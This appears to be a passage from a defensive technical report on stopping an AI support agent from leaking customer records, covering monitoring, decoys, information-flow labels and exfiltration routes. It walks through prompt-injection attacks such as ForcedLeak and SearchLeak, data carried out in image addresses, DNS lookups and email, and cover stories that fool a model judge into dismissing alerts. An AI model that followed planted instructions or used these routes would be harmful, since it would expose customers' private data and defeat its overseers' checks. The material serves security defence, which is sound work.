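Suppose the shop monitors the total number of customers its agent looks up each day. This daily total has a standard deviation of *σ*, and a thief adds *r* records a day. Khilar cites a standard statistical result that the best possible test needs about ln(1/*α*)/*D* days on average to detect such a change, where *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm and *D* measures how different the traffic looks with and without the thief.

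If the daily total follows a bell curve, *D* equals *r*²/(2*σ*²). The average time to detection is then 2*σ*² ln(1/*α*)/*r*², and multiplying by *r* gives the average loss:

2*σ*² ln(1/*α*)/*r* records.

The thief's daily rate is in the denominator, so a slower thief takes more records before the shop notices. With *σ* at 500 and a 1% chance of a false alarm, a thief who takes 900 records a day is caught after about three days, with 2,600 records. One who takes 90 a day is caught after about 284 days, with 25,600 records, though some of the data will be out of date by then. These are averages for an ideal test tuned in advance to the theft it has to detect, and a real monitor would be slower.

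### Decoy records

A decoy, which security engineers sometimes call a honeytoken, is the record of an invented customer that no honest request should ever touch. The shop adds decoys with believable names and orders to its database, and the scanner raises an alarm if one appears in a tool output. Decoys are useful here because an alarm becomes more likely as an attacker takes more records, even if the attacker works slowly or uses many chats.

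If the shop scatters *M* decoys at random among *N* real customers, an attacker who takes records in random order will get an average of *N*/(*M* + 1) real ones before reaching a decoy. With 200 decoys among 200,000 customers, that is about 995. The attacker who takes nine records per chat, and who could otherwise continue for 222 days, would set off the alarm on the second day on average, with a 95% chance of setting it off within about 3,000 records. With 2,000 decoys, the average number of real records taken before the alarm falls to about 100.

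Decoys should produce few false alarms, but a customer who mistypes a consecutive order number could land on one. If 500 customers a day mistyped a number, 200 decoys would cause a false alarm about every two days. If order numbers had seven random digits instead, one mistyped number in 50,000 would hit a decoy, causing a false alarm about every 100 days. The scanner could also wait for a second decoy in the same day before it blocks anyone.

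Decoy records are a bigger nuisance in staff searches. A manager's list of late deliveries would include these invented customers unless the shop left them out of reports. But if it did, an attacker whose planted message made the agent run the same report wouldn't retrieve any decoys either. Decoys don't help against an attacker who works from a leaked list of real email addresses. If the shop adds decoy addresses to its own mailing list, a leak of that list will at least include them.

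The shop has to keep the decoys secret and make them look ordinary. If none of them has a purchase history, an attacker can learn to skip them. These figures are calculated, because there seem to be no published measurements of decoys in a support agent's data.

### Fixed rules, learned baselines and a model as judge

Staff can immediately understand why a fixed limit of ten customers raised an alarm. Another simple method, Splunk's *Spike in exported records from Salesforce cloud*, adds up the rows each user reads per day and looks for sudden increases. Salesforce's own alarm compares each user's activity with their past behaviour, so it would flag someone who typically downloads 10 accounts and suddenly takes 1,000.

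Learned baselines can adapt to an employee who reads many records every day, but they need time to learn. F5, which sells an API protection product, says in its documentation that detecting enumeration typically requires enough traffic and several rounds of analysis. Rittinghouse and Huang tell analysts to expect noisy alarms during a new agent's first 14 days or so. A fixed rule works from the first day, so the shop could start with one and add a baseline later.

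Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better for Salesforce's team than a score for the complexity of database queries. The team built the score expecting attackers to write complicated queries. It failed because the agents write the queries, so it mostly reflected how each agent had been designed.

Few evaluations of these scanners have been published. Cloudflare's documentation gives no accuracy figures. Salesforce's system reduced about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, but the team had not finished checking whether past alerts were correct. Analysts can keep up with that many alerts, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

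*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the closest controlled test, a simulation of a large technology company that included 39 cases of bulk copying that left a trace in only one log. The detection system found none of them until Canale added volume baselines, which compared the number of rows each account read from a table with the usual number for that hour. The system then found 29, with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24, and their false alarms all came from nightly backups.

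These results suggest that counting is promising, but Canale wrote the baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped detection, and the data came from a simulator. The complete system found 88% of attacks of the types it had been tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had kept out of the tuning.

#### A model that reads the alarms

A language model could read each flagged session and judge whether the person had a good reason for their requests. Unlike a count, it could recognise a mother asking about her children's orders. In Canale's simulation, two Gemini models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had found.

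With the shop's limit of three, those rates would cut false alarms from 150 to 15 and real ones from five to about three. Staff would have far fewer alerts to review but would miss about two attackers.

An attacker can also write text meant to persuade the judge. Canale let an attacker place text in fields such as a command line or a written justification, see the verdict and try again. Plain orders to ignore the alarm rarely worked. Believable cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorised the work, worked better. Among attacks it had not dismissed without a cover story, the smaller model dismissed 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% within four. Someone in a support chat could just as easily pose as a warehouse manager.

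Canale got better results by restricting what the model could decide. The highest-risk alarms went straight to human analysts, and the model could dismiss others only when it was very confident. This cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three simulated runs, Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement, but in three new runs it missed 4 of 23.

Uber has used a model as judge on real traffic from its employees' AI assistants, not from customer service. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which one model screens each session and another investigates suspicious ones. On Uber's own benchmark, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. In production, analysts judged 49% of the alerts to be false and another 17% to be harmless activity such as authorised security tests. The higher share of false alarms in production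 isn't surprising, because real attacks are much rarer than in the benchmark, which had one attack for every six harmless tasks.

The system took an average of 18.5 seconds and cost 2.4 cents per benchmark task. At that price, the shop would pay $1,200 a day to check all 50,000 sessions, and customers would not want to wait 18 seconds for each answer. Uber used a simple pattern check to catch passwords and similar secrets before a prompt went out. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real secrets. Li and colleagues found that such checks work well for known patterns but fail when detecting an attack requires understanding context.

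Customer numbers are also a known pattern, so the shop can use ordinary code to count them and block any session that reaches ten customers, whatever explanation the person gives. A model could sort the alarms from sessions with three to nine customers after the chat has ended. The model would be harder to fool if it saw only the counts and the types of data requested. Salesforce's monitoring works this way because, for privacy reasons, the company can't inspect what its customers' users write. Without the conversation, though, the model couldn't recognise the mother with three children.

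## How can a system decide which records may leave in a reply?

Once a record has passed the lookup rules and the scanner, it is in the model's context, and the shop's last chance to stop it is just before the reply is sent. Ordinary code should decide whether the reply may include it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model deciding what to disclose relies on a conversation the attacker is helping to write. If the attacker makes a disclosure look like routine work, the model may never apply its privacy instructions.

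### The release rule

Suppose the agent drafts a reply to customer *c* for purpose *p*, such as answering a delivery question, and the draft contains data from a set of records *D*. The shop's code releases it only if three conditions hold:

- owner(*r*) = *c* for every record *r* in *D*
- fields(*r*) ⊆ *F*(*p*) for every record *r* in *D*
- |*D*| ≤ *k*(*p*)

The first condition repeats the owner check on the outgoing data. The second requires all the record's fields that appear in the draft, written fields(*r*), to be on *F*(*p*), the list allowed for that purpose. The third caps the number of records at *k*(*p*). For delivery questions, the shop might allow the order's status and delivery date, with a cap of ten orders.

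| Draft reply to customer 7310 | Whose record | Fields in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 48213 left on Tuesday and should arrive on Thursday | Hers | Status, delivery date | Allowed |
| The same, plus her address and the last digits of her card | Hers | Status, delivery date, address, card digits | Trimmed to the status and date |
| Order 48212 arrived yesterday | Another customer's | Status, delivery date | Blocked |

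The shop withholds a customer's own address from her because it knows only that the person in the chat could log in or read her email. A former partner who can do either may be looking for that address. Correcting the address is a different purpose with its own list, and the shop can ask for a new code first.

The code blocks the entire third draft because a stranger's order in the reply points to a bug in the lookup check. The cap matters mostly for large accounts, such as a business customer with 3,000 deliveries whose password has leaked.

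The field list belongs in code because a model's judgement of what is sensitive can differ from the shop's. Alizadeh and colleagues found that models in the simulated bank protected passwords much better than addresses. The purpose shouldn't depend on the model's judgement either, or an attacker could manipulate the model into picking the purpose with the longest field list. The shop can instead tie the purpose to the tool that fetched the record.

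The code also has to check every way data can leave the system. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assessed the risk that a malicious customer would extract other people's records from an agent that handles support email. Cutting off network access for the agent's command-line tool didn't lower the risk rating, because emails and images could still carry the data out.

### Scanning the finished text

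The easiest way to add such a rule to an existing agent is to scan each reply before the customer sees it. A pattern can find text with a fixed format, such as a card number or an email address, and a classifier can look for names and street addresses, which vary more. The software then redacts, or blanks out, what it finds.

Scanning replies needs no changes to the tools or the model, and it catches a whole record pasted into the chat by mistake. Its main weakness is that the text doesn't show whose data it contains. A street address looks the same whether it belongs to the customer or to someone else. The shop can partly solve this by listing every value the tools have returned in the session, along with its owner, and searching the reply for those values.

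That search fails if the model paraphrases, translates or encodes a value, which an attacker can ask it to do. Shim and colleagues note that pattern-based detectors miss reworded information and that text-similarity software does badly on short or rearranged replies. A second language model can detect some rewording, but if it is given only the reply, it cannot reliably identify where the information came from.

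Scanners also raise false alarms. They might redact the shop's own returns address, for example. If the shop's 50,000 daily sessions average four replies each, a scanner that wrongly redacts something in 0.5% of replies spoils 1,000 a day. Scanning slows the chat as well. Many chat windows show words as the model produces them, but a scanner can't recognise a phone number from its first three digits, so the software has to hold some text back until the scanner has checked it.

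### Replies with blanks for the data

The shop can instead have the model write a reply that contains no customer data. The model writes "Your parcel left on {ship_date} and should arrive on {delivery_date}", and ordinary code fills in the two placeholders from an order that has passed the owner check. Even if someone fools the model into writing {home_address}, the code leaves the address out because that field isn't on the list.

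This works only if the tool gives the model the field names without their values. If a value, such as an address, is in the context, the model can write it in the reply.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a design with two models, based on an earlier proposal by Willison. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, the software stores it under a variable name, which the privileged model can use without receiving the address itself. In one example, an assistant for recruiters writes a summary with gaps for each candidate's years of experience, and a program fills them in. A dishonest candidate could still get a false number into their own gap.

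For customer service, the paper suggests a simpler design in which software compares each message with a list of approved requests, runs the closest match and sends the result straight back. Its example is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. If a model has to tidy up the result first, the software deletes the customer's message from the model's context so that instructions in the message can't influence the wording. According to the paper, the list will probably block honest requests that the developers didn't think of, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

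Placeholders suit a question like "Where is my parcel?", which has the same kind of answer every time. They are awkward when the answer depends on the value. If a customer asks whether her parcel will come before a birthday on Friday, a model without access to the delivery date can't compare the two dates, so the shop would have to write a small function to do it. Free-text fields are another problem, because a note on an order could contain a neighbour's phone number, which the code would copy into the reply with the rest of the note.

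### Labels that travel with the data

A more flexible approach lets the system handle real values but attaches a provenance label to each one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these methods, explains that, unlike text scanning, this allows rules based on a value's origin and use as well as its content. Computer scientists call this information-flow control and used it for ordinary programs long before language models.

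Suppose each label lists who may read the data. Order 48213 belongs to customer 7310, so its readers are 7310 and the shop's staff. Order 48212 belongs to customer 5502, so its readers are 5502 and the staff. If a reply draws on both orders, only people allowed to read both may receive it:

{7310, staff} ∩ {5502, staff} = {staff}

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Before a tool sends anything, FIDES checks that every recipient is on the combined list of readers. A second label records whether the data came from a trusted source. Anything derived even partly from an untrusted email counts as untrusted.

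#### One record can taint the whole reply

An engineer can trace which inputs an ordinary program used to produce a result. This is harder with a language model because it computes each word from its whole context, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes mixes information from several sources. If order 48212 was in the context, nobody can be sure which sentences it affected. The safe assumption is that it affected all of them, so the system can send the reply only to staff, even if it is just a greeting. Earlier messages stay in the context, so the same restriction applies to every later reply in the chat.

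The paper calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. It suggests softer labels that estimate how much of each source is in an output. Those would let more replies through, but the shop would have to set a limit on how much of another customer's order a reply may contain.

FIDES avoids the problem by keeping restricted data out of the main model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or query a quarantined model about it and receive the answer in a new variable with the same restrictions. It can also read the variable's contents, but then the conversation takes on the variable's label.

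#### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, makes the separation stricter by fixing the plan before the system reads any data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model without tools extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it.
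4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code looks at the tags and allows or denies the call.

In the shop, the program might fetch an order, have the quarantined model summarise the delivery notes, and email the summary to the customer. An instruction planted in the notes could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a second email, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The tags are still necessary because, without them, corrupted data could change what an approved email contained or where it went.

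#### Who counts as trusted

Both designs assume that the user is honest and that attacks come from outside data. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but in a public chat the attacker may be the user. If she asks for a stranger's order, the privileged model can write a valid program to fetch and send it. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this, because the plan is based on her request.

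The reader labels can still stop her if the code checks them against the verified customer. FIDES as published doesn't do this by default, because it checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. Costa and colleagues say a developer can extend the check to replies, and a shop with a public chat would have to do so.

### How well the labels work, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo, the same simulated environment that Alizadeh and colleagues used. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 planted messages succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its model can open the variables and read the planted text. A stricter design, whose model could never open them, let no attacks through even without the checks, but it completed fewer tasks than FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against any of the designs they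 tried, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged.

The checks prevented a lot of honest work too. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack under way.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

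The simple average of task completion rates across the four settings falls from 84% to 42% when the checks are added to an ordinary agent, and rises to 50% with FIDES. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary tool calls. With FIDES, OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

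FIDES hid data in these tests only if it was untrusted, whether or not it was private, so the results are better evidence about planted instructions than about confidential records. A shop whose database fields are mostly trustworthy might lose fewer tasks, but the tests didn't measure that.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type, including CaMeL and FIDES, cut task completion by up to 30% on the same benchmark. A shop should probably plan for a drop of up to 30%.

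Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also think the usual comparison understates the value of labels, because real agents often ask a person to approve risky actions, whereas the unprotected agent in a benchmark acts freely. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent could finish without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way. Basic labels raised this to 35.5% and FIDES to 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could take them into account when planning.

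The right measure for the shop is the number of tasks finished without approval, because approvals take a lot of staff time at its scale. If 5% of its 50,000 daily sessions needed a one-minute approval, staff would spend about 42 hours a day on them.

#### Labels lost between agents

Some companies divide the work among several agents, such as one that reads the database and another that sends messages. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL is not enough. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

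Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the labels stay attached when one agent passes data to another. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when labels were also carried between agents. The drop in completed tasks was modest for the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved. They tested without policies about who may read what, so the figures measure how often attackers took control of an agent, not how well reader labels control who sees the data.

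#### Checks before and after

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. The shop could require that every possible path through the program verify the customer before it sends order data. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it to the model as an example of what to fix. Because the checker simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python makes programs hard to analyze in advance.

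NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), looks for leaks after the reply has gone out by reconstructing how data travelled from a source to an exit. It works offline, so the shop can use it to find out which records left but not to hold back the reply. On a purpose-built benchmark of 400 scenarios, 92.1% of the flows it flagged were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928 out of 1, against 0.522 for FIDES.

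#### FlowSeal

The design closest to the release rule is FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues built for personal assistants that hold someone's private information. Each protected record has an owner and a list of permitted recipients. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, code outside the model checks whether the recipient is authorised. If not, a separate model compares the draft with the protected records the agent may have used, and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This model never receives the attacker's conversation.

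Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with other defences in 105 simulated scenarios and ran each scenario three times. In the attack shown here, the attacker presented the extraction as joint work on a shared document.

| Defence | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed | Items shared when the owner would consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for consent | 31.8% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
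| Prompt with step-by-step consent checks | 52.2% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

The message filter did worst on both leaks and harmless tasks, which suggests that scanning replies alone may work poorly. But it was designed to work alongside an input filter, and it was tested here without one.

FlowSeal's formal guarantee depends on the checking model making no mistakes. Shim and colleagues found that the checker's main weakness was paraphrase. When they removed the checker and blocked everything it would have reviewed, leaks stayed low, at 1.3%. But the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, because every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored requests for consent.

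Each run cost an extra 1.7 cents and took 37% longer. If the shop paid the same extra amount for each session, it would spend another $850 a day. The tests did not cover prompt injection, so a shop would need another defence against planted instructions.

For routine delivery questions, placeholders seem the better choice for the shop, since a model that never receives an address can't paraphrase it. Labels are more useful for complaints and other work that requires a model to read the records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using labels in addition to strict access limits. Those limits would also keep most other customers' records out of the context.

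### Yes-or-no answers

A reply can disclose something about a person without containing any part of a record. *Design Patterns* describes someone who asks a booking assistant whether a friend has any reservations that week, supposedly to plan a surprise party. The answer "yes" contains no name, date or place, so a scanner finds nothing to redact. At the shop, an attacker could ask whether an account exists for an email address.

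Several yes-or-no answers can together reveal a full value. Each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so *n* answers can distinguish between 2^*n* values. There are 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, and 2^34 is about 17 billion, so 34 well-chosen questions are enough to find one. At five seconds per question, that takes less than three minutes.

FIDES can label yes-or-no answers separately because they carry so little information. A policy can then reasonably let an agent act on such an answer even if it came from an untrusted email, because a single "yes" is too short to contain a planted instruction. Applying the same exception to private data would be a mistake, because a yes or no may be all the attacker wants to learn.

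An agent can also reveal private information through its actions. Shim and colleagues had an attacker ask the agent to tidy a list that mixed true and false details about someone. The agent deleted the false details, so the attacker could tell that the remaining ones were true. This revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the agent had the step-by-step consent prompt, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in FIDES, which controls the data that flows into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tool. Similarly, if the shop's agent offers to send a code only when an account exists, anyone who gets the offer learns that the account exists.

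The shop should treat an answer about a record as part of that record and apply the owner check to it. For account recovery, where the customer can't log in yet, the agent can say that if the address has an account, a message is on its way. It should give this reply, and take the same time to give it, whether or not the account exists.

### Totals

Totals can expose individuals as well. Suppose the shop gives one of its suppliers an assistant that reports only totals and refuses any that cover fewer than five customers. The supplier asks about one village:

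- All six customers there spent $1,840 this year.
- The five who joined before June spent $1,610.

The difference, $230, is what the sixth customer spent. A supplier who knows that a neighbour joined in July now knows the neighbour's spending. Both answers met the minimum of five, and neither contained a customer's record.

A higher minimum doesn't solve this, because totals for 1,000 and 999 customers still differ by one person. The shop could refuse a total that overlaps too much with an earlier one, but it would have to record every question, and two suppliers could still combine their answers. Rounding to the nearest $500 would turn the two totals into $2,000 and $1,500. The $500 difference would be misleading, but so would the totals for a village this small. The simplest solution is to offer only a few fixed reports on groups that don't overlap.

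Reader labels are too strict for figures that combine many customers' records. Only staff could read a figure based on 200,000 customers' orders, so the agent couldn't tell a customer that deliveries take three days on average. Someone at the shop has to approve such figures for release, an exception known as declassification.

### Honest requests that the rule refuses

If a husband asks when the sofa will arrive, the owner check fails because his wife ordered it from her account, even though he lives at the delivery address and will receive it. Carers, office assistants and gift recipients have the same problem. The shop can't make an exception for anyone who knows the order number and address, because a former partner might know both.

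The system can let a record's owner add a reader. The wife could name her husband when she places the order, and the order's label would then list both of them as readers of the delivery date but only her as a reader of the payment details. His permission could expire when the sofa arrives. If she didn't name him in advance, the agent could message her to ask for permission, and not tell him whether the order exists until she agrees.

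FlowSeal has a consent step like this, but it often failed, as the last column of its results shows. The owners in that test would have agreed if asked, yet only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. One reason was that the agent asked about 0.7 times per conversation instead of roughly once. If 1% of the shop's sessions involved someone else's order and consent worked no better than this, about 336 of those 500 people would get no answer each day.

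Part of that failure may be avoidable. In FlowSeal the model decides whether to ask for consent, but a shop could have its code send the request whenever the owner check fails. The shop would then need to limit requests per order, or an attacker could pester a customer until she tapped "yes" to stop the messages. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let their agent ask for blanket permission to release private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The wife's permission should likewise cover one person and one order.

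## How are links, images and emails stopped from carrying records out?

A reply to a customer can also send data to someone else. If the reply contains an image from an outside server, the customer's browser requests the image from that server, and the request includes the image's full address. If the agent has put a record into that address, the customer sees only a picture or an empty box, but whoever runs the server can read the record in its log.

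Image addresses can carry customer records because websites routinely put data in them, such as the width a picture should have. If the outsider's server accepts image addresses of 2,000 characters and a customer's email address takes 25, one image can carry 80 email addresses. The agent would need 2,500 images to send out the email addresses of all 200,000 customers. A link can hold just as much but usually sends nothing until someone clicks it. With `send_email`, the agent can put the records in a message and send it to any address without a browser.

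These routes matter mostly to an outsider who has planted a message, since he can't see the conversation.

### ForcedLeak

The security company Noma used an image in ForcedLeak, its 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Like the later PipeLeak and SalesBleed attacks, it began with a public lead form. According to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, the researchers first asked Agentforce general-knowledge questions. It answered, which suggested that it wasn't restricted to sales work. They then chose the form's description field because its character limit left room for several instructions.

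Later, an employee asked Agentforce about the new lead, in words that Noma had chosen to resemble an everyday request. Agentforce followed both the request and the instructions in the description. It looked up the leads' email addresses in the CRM and ended its answer with an image whose URL contained them. The employee's browser requested the image from Noma's server, which logged the email addresses.

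Salesforce's content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images and other material, should have blocked the image. But the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered it, for as little as $5 according to The Hacker News, and the browser loaded the image from their server because the domain was on the list.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the expired domain and corrected its policy. On 8 September it began enforcing a second list, Trusted URLs. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) describes this list as a way to prevent the agent from generating links to untrusted domains. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw's severity score was first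 9.1 out of 10 and later 9.4.

Noma sells security for AI agents, so it had a reason to make the attack sound serious, but Salesforce's patches show the problem was real. Noma demonstrated the leak but did not report any actual theft.

### Why a list of trusted domains needs upkeep

A content security policy lists the domains a page may connect to, regardless of who owns them. If the registration of a domain the company trusted lapses and a stranger buys it, the browser will still allow connections to it. Someone at the company therefore has to check regularly who owns each domain on the list, and delete those that no page uses any more.

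Such lists also tend to grow. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators must add every outside domain their agents need, such as a feedback form, or the agents' links to it will stop working. They can use an asterisk to allow all of a domain's subdomains. Each entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, not just to its agents, so an employee who adds a domain for another purpose may also open a route for records to leave through an agent.

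A domain with a respectable owner can still be a poor choice for the trusted list if anyone can create content there. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a newer assistant that removes web addresses from its answers by default. That default is sensible, but the example given of a domain to add is Google Docs, where anyone can create a document or form. The security company PromptArmor advises Salesforce's customers to avoid wildcard entries that cover sites with user-generated content, and to forbid images from a listed domain unless the agent needs to show them.

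A trusted site can also forward data to an attacker. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for employees, that began when the victim clicked a link containing instructions. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into an image address. The policy allowed images from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has a feature that fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. The victim's browser contacted Bing, which then sent the attacker's server a request containing the title. The browser followed its policy, but the policy doesn't apply to requests that Bing's servers make.

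Copilot also had a filter that turned images in its answers into harmless text, but the filter ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which it rated critical. Taler recommends checking the output when the browser displays it, and checking the list for domains that fetch any address a user gives them.

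Trusted URLs, which redacts links, also had a gap. Poireault reports that SalesBleed, the 2026 attack that sent data through DNS, evaded the redaction. A domain name can have at most 253 characters, so each lookup carries much less data than an image address, perhaps fewer than ten customers' email addresses. But an agent can cause many lookups, and a single one can carry a customer's home address.

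#### Checking the whole address

The shop can make its rule stricter by checking where each link came from. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, lets companies keep a link if a trusted tool returned it, if it leads to a trusted domain or if the user supplied it. Companies can strip all other links, including any the model invented. If the shop accepted only exact copies of links from its own tools, a link would fail the check if the agent had added a customer's phone number to it.

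Links copied unchanged from untrusted text can also leak records. Suppose an outsider's email contains ten image addresses, one for each digit. An agent can send a phone number to the outsider's server by displaying the images in the order of the number's digits. The software therefore has to remove links that came from the email, even if the agent copied them exactly.

### Closing one outlet is not enough

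After Salesforce restricted links, Capsule's PipeLeak attack sent CRM data out by email. Van hamme and colleagues used MATRA, their method for estimating the risks of a particular agent, to analyse the same problem. Their example is an online booking company run by a single developer, who uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to query the customer database and answer support emails. The developer gives the agent orders through Telegram.

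A malicious customer could send a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The agent would then query the database with its command-line tool. It could send the results out by using the same tool to contact a server, sending an email with its messaging tool, or putting the data in an image address in its Telegram reply to the developer. Telegram loads such images without a click.

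The developer can block the first route by running the command-line tool in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, with no network access. But the messaging tool runs outside the container, so it can still send email, and Telegram still loads the image.

MATRA's scoring explains why the risk doesn't fall. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and assumes that an attacker will take the easiest path. The attack needs both a way to manipulate the agent and a way to get the data out, so the harder of the two sets the likelihood:

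risk = impact × min(easiest manipulation, easiest way out)

| Protection | Impact | Easiest manipulation | Easiest way out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9, very high |
| Container without network access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9, very high |
| The same, plus a recipient list and removal of suspicious addresses | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3, moderate |

The manipulation score stays at 3 throughout because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. All the improvement comes from blocking the ways records can leave, and none appears until the last easy one is blocked.

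These are expert judgements on a coarse scale, not results of attacks on a running system. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may underestimate the risk when there are several moderately easy routes. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because an attacker with three routes can still use the other two when one is closed.

### Rules for the chat window and the email tool

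The shop can combine several controls, each of which leaves something open.

| Control | What it blocks | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| No outside images | Data in image addresses | Data in links and emails |
| List of allowed domains | Links and images from unknown servers | Data sent to expired domains or through sites that pass requests on |
| List of allowed recipients | Email to strangers | Email to an attacker who is on the list |
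| Email only to the verified customer's address | Email to anyone else | Another person's record, sent to an attacker with a genuine account |
| Human approval of emails | Messages that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Messages the reviewer misses, and data in images |

The shop loses very little by banning outside images, because its agent answers questions about parcels and returns, which it can do in plain text. If the shop wants product photos in the chat, its own software can add them from its own server, using the product number. The same ban has to apply to the agent's emails and to the screen on which employees read its summaries, because a content security policy protects only the web page it comes with and has no effect in a customer's email program or an app like Telegram.

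Links are harder to give up, since customers want to track their parcels on the carrier's website. The model can leave a placeholder, and ordinary code can replace it with a link built from the carrier's fixed address and the order's tracking number.

#### Who may receive an email

VentureBeat advised companies with Copilot Studio agents exposed to ShareLeak to let those agents email only addresses within the company's own organisation. That suits an agent that sorts leads for the sales team, but a support agent has to write to customers.

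Allowing email only to the shop's customers wouldn't be much better. In the MATRA scenario the attacker is a customer, and the company may have good reason to answer him. Any list that allows ordinary support replies would probably include his address, so the shop has to decide which records it may send to which customer.

The safest version of `send_email` has no field for the recipient. The model supplies the text, and the shop's code sends it to the address on the verified customer's account. An injected instruction therefore can't make a stranger the recipient. The code must also control the CC, BCC and reply-to fields, or the agent could still add a second recipient.

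This rule also helps with the overnight inbox, where senders can forge their address. Suppose an outsider writes in a customer's name and asks where her parcel is. If the agent replies directly to the message, its answer may go to a reply-to address the outsider has set. If the code uses the address on the order, the answer goes to the customer instead of the outsider, though she never asked the question.

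An attacker can get around the rule if the agent can change the email address on an account and then write to the new one. The shop should confirm any change through the old address, and could hold back emails containing order details for a day or two afterwards. Customers who have lost access to their old address will need another way to prove who they are.

Even when the recipient is fixed, the shop has to check whose records are in the message. Any other tool whose output an outsider can read, such as one that adds comments to a support ticket, needs the same restrictions as email.

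### The dispute over human approval

Salesforce responded to PipeLeak by recommending that a person approve the agent's actions. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the route by which data left "configuration-specific", because its customers could already turn on an approval step. By that reasoning, a company that left approval off was partly responsible for its own exposure.

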